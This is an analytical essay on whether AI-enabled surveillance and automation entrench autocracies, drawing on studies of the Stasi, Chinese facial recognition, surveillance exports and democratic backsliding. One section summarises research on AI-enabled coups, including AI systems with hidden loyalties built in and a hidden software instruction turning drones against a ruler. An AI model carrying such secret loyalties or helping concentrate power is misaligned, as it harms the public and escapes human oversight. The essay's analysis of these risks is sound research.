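Predictive software should work better against coups than against protests, because only a few people are in a position to stage a coup. Suppose 2,000 officers command troops who could reach the presidential palace, and 20 of them are plotting. A tool that is right 99 percent of the time would flag about 20 plotters and 20 innocent officers, so half of its flags would be correct. If the same tool searched a city of 10 million for 1,000 protest organizers, only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

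False positives are more dangerous when the suspects are generals than when they are students, because a wrongly suspected general has troops and a new reason to use them. Discovering a real plot can also prompt the plotters to act sooner. Western officials told The Wall Street Journal that Russia's security service learned of Yevgeny Prigozhin's plan for a mutiny in June 2023 about two days in advance, and that he then moved early. His mercenaries still captured a military headquarters and drove most of the way to Moscow before he agreed to stop.

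Dictators often reduce the risk of disloyalty by promoting loyal people over able ones. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI could ease this trade-off. Software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings, so the ruler doesn't have to trust informers who have their own interests. A ruler could then risk appointing more capable people. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects the same tools to expose officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate.

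Gunitsky's example is China's Zero Trust system, which looks for corruption by comparing records from different government databases. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. But only 30 cities and counties had tried it, and some had switched it off, partly because officials were uncomfortable with it. A ruler who wants to monitor officials usually needs other officials to install the system.

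The evidence on Chinese military officers is harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers over alleged corruption, including He Weidong, the second-ranking vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Xi removed him without visible resistance, which suggests firm control. But Xi had promoted him to that post only three years earlier, so whatever vetting he received had failed. Outsiders don't know whether digital surveillance played any part.

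Surveillance may also affect whether a ruler liberalizes without a crisis. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and coup partly from the leader's health. They argue that leaders liberalize when the greater threat comes from the public and become more autocratic when it comes from insiders. If surveillance reduces the risk of revolution more than the risk of a coup, rulers have one less reason to liberalize.

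### Who watches the security service?

The people who run surveillance are well placed to use it against the ruler. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who led the investigation, headed the military security command, whose job included preventing coups. That December he used the investigation to arrest the army's chief of staff and take control of the army.

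Many rulers have guarded against their own security services by creating several agencies that spy on one another. The agencies then hide information from each other, so the ruler sees less. Rinaldi and Mei found that China's leaders hope AI platforms will let them see across their divided bureaucracy. But a system that combines everyone's records is also more valuable to whoever runs it. China has had trouble with its security chiefs before. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the police and courts until 2012, was sentenced to life in prison in 2015 for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets.

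AI can record every search an officer makes and report unusual ones to the ruler. That reduces the number of people the ruler has to trust, perhaps from thousands of officers to a few dozen technicians who could alter the records.

### Lost wars and economic crises

Treisman found that lost wars and economic crises matter only if they force the leader out. Surveillance therefore doesn't have to prevent these crises if it can keep the ruler in power through them by identifying the officers and ministers who are starting to look for a replacement.

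Surveillance would do little to prevent the mistakes that start these crises. Argentina's military ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought a British military response was "absolutely improbable". Watching Argentines more closely would not have helped him predict Margaret Thatcher's response. Surveillance also cannot replace the money a government needs to pay its police. It can show which cities are angriest about food prices, and a government that still has some money could send help there first.

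### East Germany in 1989

East Germany is the hardest case for the claim that surveillance prevents uprisings. In 1989 the Stasi had 170,000 to 190,000 informers in addition to its regular staff.

The Stasi knew the organized opposition well. A report of June 1, 1989 counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members, including a hard core of about 60. Informers had risen high in the opposition. Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, who each led one of the new parties that formed that autumn, had both worked for the Stasi. Its analysts also understood why ordinary people were unhappy. In September they listed the reasons people gave for leaving the country, which included shortages of goods, poor services and limits on travel.

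The leaders made little use of this. On August 31 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like the one in June 1953 was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, since the Stasi existed to prevent one. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because they reminded him of the Western press.

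The crisis began outside the country, when Hungary opened its border with Austria in September and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, 28 times the number of activists the Stasi had counted in the whole country. By then, arresting the hard core would have made little difference. The government had about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen ready, but some militiamen had refused to turn up, and the Soviet troops stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Local officials asked Berlin what to do, got no clear answer in time and let the march go ahead.

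Honecker's colleagues, including Mielke, removed him the following week. On November 9 a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross the border immediately, and the guards at the Berlin Wall gave way to the crowds. The country held free elections in March 1990.

Better surveillance might not have warned the East German government, because the people who marched had not expected to. Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, 18 percent said they had expected one but not so quickly, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. A complete record of everyone's private opinions would have revealed the discontent, but not how many people would march once others did.

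AI could have identified thousands of the Leipzig marchers from photographs, and the police could have visited them afterward, as Chinese police did with protesters in 2022. But on October 9, 1989, the East German government had to decide whether to shoot, and it could not be sure its men would obey. China's leaders had faced the same problem four months earlier. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing. The party replaced him, and his army and others carried out the order.

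### Replacing the people who might refuse

Seizing or keeping power by force has always taken the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if obedient AI replaced soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, could be enough. The systems might be openly loyal to the leader, or have secret loyalties that someone built into them. A small group might also have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate of the chance of such a coup, based on judgment rather than a calculation from past cases, as about 10 percent over the next 30 years.

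*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states and economies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part in them. A government that no longer needs soldiers who might sympathize with a crowd has one less reason to care what the crowd wants.

The same technology could also make coups easier. In Leipzig, thousands of men would each have had to decide whether to shoot. With a drone fleet, one engineer could hide an instruction in the software that turned every drone against the ruler at once. Far fewer people would be in a position to betray the ruler, but each could do more damage. A ruler who bought the system abroad would have to trust the country that built it.

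Some critics doubt that AI can replace a regime's officials and enforcers. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even artificial general intelligence would not make it possible to run a bureaucracy without humans. Lian also expects autocrats to keep relying on human enforcers, at a cost that will rise in unexpected ways. These objections are convincing for daily government work, such as settling the neighborhood disputes that Guo studied, but weaker for the use of force in an emergency. A ruler might need machines to clear a square on only a few nights in 20 years, and human officers could do everything else.

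AI systems could also refuse orders. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, considers whether they should reject illegal orders and notes that legal ones can have intolerable results too. Refusing illegal orders might restrain an elected president who tried to seize power, but it would do much less in an established autocracy, where the ruler writes the laws and can choose a model that never refuses.

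### Better information, or more flattering information

Treisman distinguishes mistakes of information, in which a ruler reasons well from false beliefs, from mistakes of calculation, in which the beliefs are accurate but the reasoning is bad. Surveillance could prevent some mistakes of information. In 1990 Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, lost an election after trusting polls that gave him a huge lead. He was writing his acceptance speech when voting ended. Software that analyzed private messages might have warned him, if people were more honest with their friends than with pollsters.

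But a ruler can mistake the quiet that surveillance produces for support, and officials like Mielke's commander may encourage the mistake. Treisman also suspects that leaders become more overconfident and hear less bad news the longer they rule. If so, surveillance that helps a ruler survive small threats for another ten years could make a large mistake more likely by the end of that decade.

Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years and had one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe. In December 1989, protests broke out in the city of Timișoara. He called a rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had, and state television broadcast it live. The crowd booed him. The army changed sides the next day, and he fled the capital by helicopter.

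## Does a regime still need free and educated people to prosper?

Monitoring does little to relieve the economic pressures on an autocrat, because police can stop a strike by detaining its organizer but can't force an engineer to have good ideas. Modernization theorists assumed that a country needs many educated people who think for themselves to grow rich, and that these people will eventually make demands on their rulers. If surveillance makes them too cautious to do good work, a ruler has to choose between control and prosperity, though the ruler may not need them if AI can do their work.

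### Police contracts and software companies

Beraja and colleagues, who linked facial recognition in China to less unrest, also studied the companies that sold it. They looked at each company's first contract with a police or other security agency and counted it as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after a politically motivated contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments.

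The companies had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and the result was similar when the researchers used unrest predicted from the weather. One likely reason for the gains is that a company can use the skills and data from analyzing police video to build products for shops or banks.

Other government contracts might have helped companies as much as police contracts did. Companies with police contracts produced about ten more products than companies with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. But adjusting for company size and contract value cuts the gap to four products, which is not statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment may remove too much, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

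The chance that a company began exporting roughly tripled, rising by 3 to 4 percentage points. But only about 1 percent of companies with these police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the finding depends on very few firms. Companies without contracts showed no sign of harm, even if they shared a city or parent company with one that had a contract.

These results are evidence that an autocracy can produce advanced technology, at least when the ruler wants it, but they show much less about a whole economy. Beraja and colleagues studied only facial-recognition companies, so they couldn't tell whether the industry drew engineers and money away from other fields. Suppose, generously, that surveillance technology makes up 1 percent of an economy and that police contracts raise its output by half. Total output would rise by 0.5 percent, and a loss of just over 0.5 percent everywhere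 else would cancel the gain. The Soviet Union had a world-class aerospace industry and still fell far behind the West in most consumer goods.

### What Stasi informers cost

The best evidence on how surveillance harms the rest of an economy comes from East Germany. The government in East Berlin set nearly all policy centrally, but each of the 15 districts had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited many more informers than others. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Because a county might have had more informers for reasons of its own, such as unrest at a factory, they used only the differences that came from how heavily the Stasi spied in the rest of the district.

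In a survey that followed East Germans after reunification, people from a county with one standard deviation more informers per head (over a third of the average) earned 84 euros a month less when in work, or about 5 percent. Their share of time spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher, and they were 1.6 points less likely to be self-employed. They also trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics.

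The political effects were visible immediately after reunification. The economic ones appeared by the mid-1990s and persisted into the late 2000s, though they were smaller for people born after 1973. Lower educational attainment explains much of the economic damage. A 2015 version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, used a different method and also found fewer patents per head in heavily spied-on counties.

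The findings depend on the border comparison. Across all counties, trust was slightly higher where there were more informers, and time spent unemployed did not differ. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the damage done by surveillance.

Digital monitoring may harm the economy less than informers did. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, it damaged trust less than half as much as informers did, so if lost trust is what harms the economy, the economic damage might also be less than half as large. A ruler may also not notice harm that builds up over decades, and might welcome citizens who have lost interest in politics.

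### What autocracy costs

Surveillance could also hold back growth by keeping a country autocratic. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period in which they counted 122 democratizations and 71 returns to autocracy. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because democratization tends to follow a dip in the economy, and some recovery would probably happen anyway. They therefore tried three methods:

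- They controlled for each country's recent income and its permanent characteristics.
- They compared countries that democratized with autocracies whose economies had recently followed a similar path.
- They used only the changes that came from waves of democratization across a region, which one country's economy was unlikely to have caused.

All three methods gave similar estimates. After about 25 years of democracy, income per head was 20 to 25 percent higher than it would have been under autocracy. Investment, schooling, health care and economic reform seem to account for the gain, though the evidence on causes is weaker. The gain did not depend on how rich a country was, but it was larger where more people had secondary schooling, so an autocracy with an educated population gives up more income by not democratizing.

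The size of democracy's effect on growth is in dispute. Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* showed that dropping a few observations changes the results, and found an effect about half as large using other methods. Boix found no sign, in data going back to 1820, that past democracy helps predict income. The evidence on innovation is also mixed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracy spread, cites a study of 132 countries that found autocracies less innovative and two studies that found no such link.

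Even losing the full 20 percent would not stop an autocracy from becoming rich. Spread over 25 years, it is about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. An autocracy that grows by 4 percent a year multiplies its income by 2.7 in that time, compared with 3.2 as a democracy. A ruler who expects to lose power by democratizing has little reason to care about the difference.

### Why industry gave workers leverage

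In an influential theory, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy because they would lose power and have to live with policies that ordinary people choose, and that elites accept it when they fear those policies less or fear a revolt more.

Industry made wealth harder to redistribute and gave workers more leverage. A government can divide a landed estate among farmers who will keep growing rice, but a car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. A strike at one supplier can also stop production at many other firms. Von Knebel adds that governments needed millions of willing soldiers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars.

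Boix (2023) argues in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that the type of worker mattered too. Britain's early factories ran on unskilled labor. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and the old elite and the new factory owners opposed votes for the poor. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. In the United States, average earnings in commerce and industry more than tripled between 1937 and 1975. In his account, rising wages and more equal incomes made it possible to combine capitalism with universal suffrage.

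Treisman studied democratizations and found that most rulers had not given up power on purpose, which is a problem for any theory in which elites choose democracy. Von Knebel leaves out revolutions and considers only transitions that rulers started or helped along. But workers' leverage also matters when rulers make mistakes, because a ruler can fall by mishandling a general strike only if workers are able to hold a damaging one.

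### If machines did the work

In his 2021 chapter on AI and democracy, Boix considers partial automation, in which AI replaces all workers except the highly skilled, and full automation, in which it replaces them too.

| | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain a lot |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in rich countries | Higher | Higher |
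| Average income in poorer countries | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or lower |
| Inequality | High | Extreme, if machines are expensive |
| Owners' ability to move their wealth abroad | Greater | Much greater |

Boix thought partial automation was more likely, and relied on 2017 research that rated jobs involving new ideas as hard to automate. AI systems have since learned to write software and prove theorems, so highly educated workers look less safe from automation than they did.

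Under partial automation, a ruler would still depend on the people whom modernization theorists expected to demand freedom, but there would be fewer of them, and a few million engineers are easier to pay and watch than an entire workforce.

Full automation would reverse the changes that industry brought. Strikes would not stop production, and the army would need no conscripts. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. Most people would live on welfare and would have less reason to vote against redistribution, since redistributing a company's shares would not interrupt its machines. Employers would no longer benefit from schools. Income per head would keep rising, but it would no longer indicate the social changes that Lipset measured alongside it.

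### Is income from AI like income from oil?

Oil states already have wealth that depends little on an educated population, because better schools do not produce more oil. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in ordinary people, much as many oil states do. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

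Not all oil states neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that oil rulers spend on welfare when they need to do so to stay in power. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that look after their people, as the Gulf monarchies do, might turn out to be the most stable kind.

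The comparison with oil is imperfect, partly because software, unlike an oil well, can be moved abroad. Boix therefore expects AI wealth to be hard for governments to control, which should make its owners less afraid of democracy and give them more leverage over an autocrat. But AI also needs data centers and power stations, which a government can seize almost as easily as a well.

Sellers of AI also face more competition than sellers of oil. Oil is profitable because few countries have much of it. Several companies sell similar AI systems, and some, such as DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can run. Much of the gain from AI may therefore go to users, leaving less for the state to collect.

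The most important difference is that the oil states never industrialized, whereas China would automate after moving hundreds of millions of people to cities and educating them. These people would lose their leverage as workers, but they would still know how to organize, and many would have grown up expecting some control over their lives.

### Who would own the machines?

Full automation would be less dangerous if many people owned the machines. Boix thinks AI might become so cheap that almost anyone could run an automated workshop. The economy might then resemble the networks of craftsmen in European towns before the industrial revolution. He also discusses giving everyone a sum of capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend the returns but not the capital.

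Voters in a democracy could demand such a policy. In an autocracy, people's property is only as safe as the ruler allows. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after he angered the Communist Party.

Automation might also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers. Von Knebel cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. That could give rulers a reason to keep appeasing the public, though the weapons would also be available to terrorists.

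### What has happened so far

Labor's share of income is the main thing researchers can already measure. Boix reports that it fell in the United States from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent, and by 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013.

Language models can't have caused the decline that Boix describes, because it happened before they existed. Workers can also keep their leverage when their share of national income is low. British workers received only 45 percent of national income in 1845, but the factories could not have run without them. Leverage depends on how much production would stop if people stayed home, and in every large economy most of it still would. Chinese companies have made an effort to recruit chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, which suggests that they still need skilled people.

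The rest is a forecast. In the essay that began the series, Drago assumes a more than 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans at most economically valuable work within 20 years. He expects the political outcome to be settled one to five years after such systems become widely available. Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable, and propose developing technology that keeps people economically useful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that humans could already lose control of an AI capable of running a whole economy, which would be a bigger problem than unemployment.

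### Automation and surveillance together

Surveillance and automation would weaken citizens in different ways. Surveillance can help the police detain a strike's organizer before it starts, but the factory still needs its workers, so the police will have to find the next organizer too. A strike would no longer stop production if machines ran the factory.

Surveillance and automation would also make up for each other's weaknesses. Surveillance can't prevent skilled people from emigrating or keeping their ideas to themselves, but an automated economy would lose little if they did. Automation could leave millions without work and with good reason to protest, and surveillance could help the police keep them from organizing. If rulers of oil states share their wealth only because they need to in order to stay in power, a ruler with both technologies might not share any.

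Automation would also reduce the economic cost of surveillance. Suppose heavy monitoring makes workers 5 percent less productive, about the size of the income loss in the Stasi study. The loss to the economy is roughly that percentage multiplied by labor's share of income. If labor's share is 60 percent, the economy loses 3 percent of its output. If automation has cut the share to 20 percent, the economy loses 1 percent, so a ruler who now limits surveillance to protect growth would have much less reason to do so.

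## Are rich democracies still safe?

The best evidence that wealth protects democracies was that none richer than Argentina was in 1975 had fallen by 1990. Several above that income level have fallen since. Police in rich democracies have also begun to use facial recognition, but that alone does not show that surveillance contributed to those failures.

### Breakdowns above the old threshold

The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* counts four democracies that broke down after 2000 with higher incomes than Argentina's in 1975: Russia in 2004, Venezuela in 2008, Thailand in 2014 and Turkey in 2016. Turkey's income per head in 2015 was $26,600, nearly twice Argentina's in 1975. Good Authority points out that Turkey was well below Argentina's 1975 level during its earlier coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980.

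*Debate: Why Democracies Survive*, which analyzes democratic breakdown and survival from 1920 to 2019, concludes that rich democracies whose wealth comes from industry remain very likely to last. Russia and Venezuela, by contrast, earned much of their income from oil. The paper treats Turkey as one of a few outliers.

Turkey is also the only one of the four where digital surveillance had an obvious role, though the surveillance came after a failed coup in July 2016. Prosecutors treated use of a messaging app called ByLock as evidence of belonging to the movement they blamed for the coup, and charged tens of thousands of people. In December 2017 they admitted they had wrongly linked 11,480 phone numbers to the app.

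The V-Dem Institute records more recent declines on an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1. In its terms, an electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties than a liberal democracy. These five countries are all now richer than the old threshold:

| Country | Change of category | Change in index | Main reasons V-Dem gives |
|---|---|---|---|
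| Hungary | Liberal democracy to autocracy by 2018 | −0.45 since 2009 | Fewer checks on the government, biased elections, a restricted press |
| Serbia | Liberal democracy to autocracy by 2014 | −0.31 since 2009 | Elections that are no longer free and fair |
| United States | Liberal to electoral democracy in 2025 | −0.22 since 2023 | Power concentrated in the presidency, though elections are largely unaffected |
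| Mexico | Democracy to autocracy in 2024 | −0.21 since 2019 | One party controls the presidency and legislature and has politicized the courts |
| Greece | Liberal to electoral democracy soon after 2019 | −0.20 since 2019 | Weaker rule of law, attacks on the media |

An elected leader can do all of this without new technology.

Freedom House is less pessimistic. It still rates the United States as Free, although the country's score has fallen 12 points on a 100-point scale since 2005, including three in the latest year (Freedom House, 2026). Freedom House says 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free. One exception is Hungary, which in 2019 became the first European Union member to drop to Partly Free, Hvylya reports.

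Some governments in these richer countries have spied on their opponents. Someone used the spyware Pegasus to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the Polish opposition's 2019 election campaign, and state television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The governing party won that election but lost power in 2023. In 2022 the Greek government admitted that its intelligence service had tapped an opposition leader's phone, and the head of the service resigned. Spyware targets individual phones, so it doesn't depend on AI, although AI can help officials read what it collects.

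### Hungary votes Orbán out

Hungary is the most important case because of its income, which was roughly $30,000 per head at purchasing-power parity in 2018, or about $27,000 in the 2011 dollars Treisman uses. If V-Dem is right that Hungary was an autocracy by then, it was a rich autocracy without oil. The only one Treisman found was Singapore.

But in April 2026 Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister for 16 years. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on a turnout of 79 percent, and Orbán conceded (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Either V-Dem was wrong to classify Hungary as an autocracy, or Orbán ran an autocracy that lost an election, as Nicaragua's did in 1990. Przeworski and Limongi's rule would count Hungary as a democracy, because the governing party lost and left office.

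Surveillance came late in Hungary's democratic decline. On March 18, 2025, seven years after V-Dem began classifying the country as an autocracy, parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition for any infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, police could use it only for offenses that carried a jail sentence. The law passed in a single day, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*.

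The law did not deter the march. More than 100,000 people joined the banned event in Budapest that June, which Watermark Out News (2026) describes as one of the largest protests against Orbán's government. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial-recognition vans there. The police later said they would not take action against the marchers. Prosecutors charged the organizers in February 2026 and dropped the charges in June, after the change of government.

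An elected ruler who wants to stay in power has to win or rig elections. Facial recognition helps with that less than it helps an autocrat who fears protests, because cameras can identify people at a march but can't show how they vote. Tools that reveal an opposition party's plans or a journalist's sources would be more useful.

### Who buys facial recognition

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies sold surveillance AI to buyers in another country. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals, or 15 percent, and American companies made 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and American companies sold to 57.

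Mature democracies, defined as countries with a Polity score of at least 7, bought more on average than other buyers (18 deals each, against 8.5), largely because they are richer. But they averaged fewer deals with Chinese companies (1.6 against 2.2) and more with American ones (2.4 against 0.8).

Beraja and colleagues adjusted for wealth and distance by comparing AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such difference.

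Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, the probability that such a country bought it was about 7 percentage points higher, or nearly 10 after adjusting for the country's own trend and its trade. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and they returned to normal afterward. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese AI during unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, but not more American AI.

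In autocracies and weak democracies, buying one standard deviation more Chinese AI in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.56 on an index of election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020, nearly one standard deviation of the index among these countries. Mature democracies showed no consistent change.

This doesn't show that the technology damaged the elections. A ruler who has decided to crack down may harass the opposition and buy both rifles and cameras in the same year. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline probably both result from a government's move toward tighter control. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. This also suggests that the buyer matters more than the product. The data count announced deals but don't record how governments used what they bought.

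In the same study, only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If purchases made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine.

For rich democracies, the study's main problem is how it groups countries. Polity gave Hungary the highest possible score, 10, through 2018, so the study counts Hungary as a mature democracy alongside Denmark. An average over mature democracies can't show whether surveillance speeds up the decline of one that is already weakening.

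### Police cameras in Britain and India

Democracies use much of the same surveillance technology as autocracies. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) finds both using facial recognition, spyware, phone searches, mass interception and social media monitoring in ways that erode human rights. Its spyware cases include Poland, Greece and the US immigration agency. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and picked examples of abuse, so its report is better evidence of the range of these practices than of how common they are.

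British police park camera vans on busy streets, compare the faces of passersby with a watchlist and delete the scans that don't match. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces, which led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Error rates can be this low because the software only looks for people already on file.

Britain has no specific law on live facial recognition. The police rely on their general powers and must follow laws on data protection, human rights and equality. In 2017 and 2018, police in South Wales scanned crowds that included the campaigner Ed Bridges, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. He sued, lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras.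 It also found that the force had failed to assess the privacy risks properly or to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not ban the technology and agreed with the lower court that the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate. Police rewrote their rules and have used the technology far more since. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

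In India, police used facial recognition in 2026 to stop people on their way to protests. India's income per head is about $12,000 at purchasing-power parity, below the old threshold for a safe democracy of about $18,000 in 2025 prices, so its democracy never had the protection that wealth is supposed to give. V-Dem already classifies India as an autocracy, after a decline that began around 2009 and involved pressure on journalists, civil society and the opposition, while Freedom House rates it Partly Free.

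Delhi's police acquired facial recognition in 2018 after a court case about missing children. By the end of 2019 they were using it to screen the crowd at a rally for the prime minister. After riots in February 2020, the home minister told parliament that the police had identified more than 1,100 people by comparing footage with records that included voter cards and driving licenses.

India's protection against this is strong on paper. In 2017 nine Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state can intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion. But no law specifically governs police use of facial recognition, and a 2023 data protection act lets the central government exempt its own agencies for reasons such as public order. In 2021 police in Hyderabad stopped the activist S. Q. Masood and photographed him. He challenged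 the state's use of facial recognition, and the case was still undecided three years later, whereas Bridges got his final ruling less than three years after police first scanned him.

The European Union has gone further than either country. Its AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or stopping a terrorist attack. The rules are looser when police match photographs later. Rights groups told the European Commission that Hungary's law was "in direct breach" of the ban, according to Biometric Update. But no one had stopped the police from using it by the time the march took place, with the vans present.

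### Equipment that outlasts governments

One view is that institutions decide the outcome and surveillance tools matter little. British and Indian police have similar software, but a British court forced the police there to change their rules. Mature democracies bought twice as many surveillance systems as other countries in the trade study, and their elections did not get consistently worse. Hungary's government lost an election even though it had facial recognition and had weakened the courts and the press. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, though the country has some of the world's best digital networks.

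The opposing view is that democracies are building systems that a worse government could inherit. A leader who takes over a working camera network only has to change the watchlist, instead of spending years recruiting a secret police. Delhi's software, for example, was meant for finding children. Hungary's police already had facial recognition for serious crimes, so Orbán's government only had to change the law, which took one day. Institutions can also weaken quickly. V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the US president fell by a third in 2025.

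Hungary shows that surveillance powers can outlast the government that introduced them. In October 2026 its new parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). But ECNL, a group that defends civil society, was still campaigning to repeal the wider facial-recognition powers after Magyar took office. He has promised to restore checks and balances, and his two-thirds majority lets him change the constitution, as Orbán's did.

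Both views are probably right about different steps. A democracy's yearly risk of breakdown is the chance that voters elect someone who tries to stay in power permanently, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Surveillance mainly affects the chance of success. To use invented numbers, if 2 percent of rich democracies elected such a leader each year and one attempt in ten succeeded, the risk would be 0.2 percent a year, close to the rate Przeworski and Limongi found among countries above $5,000. If surveillance doubled the success rate, the risk would be 0.4 percent. Among 40 rich democracies, that would mean a breakdown about every six years instead of every 12, and it would take decades to distinguish the increase from chance.

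## What the long run looks like under each answer

A change in the rate at which democracies break down, or in the rate at which countries become democracies, can alter how many countries end up democratic even if the change takes decades to detect. Przeworski and Limongi's formula for the long-run share of democracies gives the size of the effect.

### Deriving the long-run share

Call the entry rate a, the breakdown rate b and the current share of democracies D. Next year's democracies are the ones that survive this year plus the autocracies that become democratic:

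next year's share = D × (1 − b) + (1 − D) × a.

The share stops changing when the world gains as many democracies as it loses, so that D × b = (1 − D) × a. Solving for D gives a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose a is 2 percent, b is 0.5 percent and the world has 100 countries. With 80 democracies and 20 autocracies, an average of 0.4 democracies break down each year and 0.4 autocracies become democratic, so the share of democracies stays at 80 percent. If the share starts anywhere else, its distance from 80 percent shrinks by a + b, or 2.5 percent, each year.

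The table shows what happens if surveillance lowers the entry rate and the breakdown rate stays at 0.5 percent. The last column starts from the current share of democracies, which the V-Dem Institute puts at 87 of 179 countries, or 48.6 percent.

| Entry rate | Expected life of an autocracy | Long-run share of democracies | After 100 years, starting at 80% | After 500 years, starting at 80% | After 100 years, starting at 48.6% |
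|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 80% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 1% | 100 years | 67% | 70% | 67% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 29% | 54% | 30% | 38% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0% | 48% | 7% | 29% |

Halving the entry rate lowers the long-run share of democracies by 13 points, but the change would be hard to notice while it was happening. In the world of 100 countries, 20 autocracies would produce about two transitions in a decade instead of four. Even at the original rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer.

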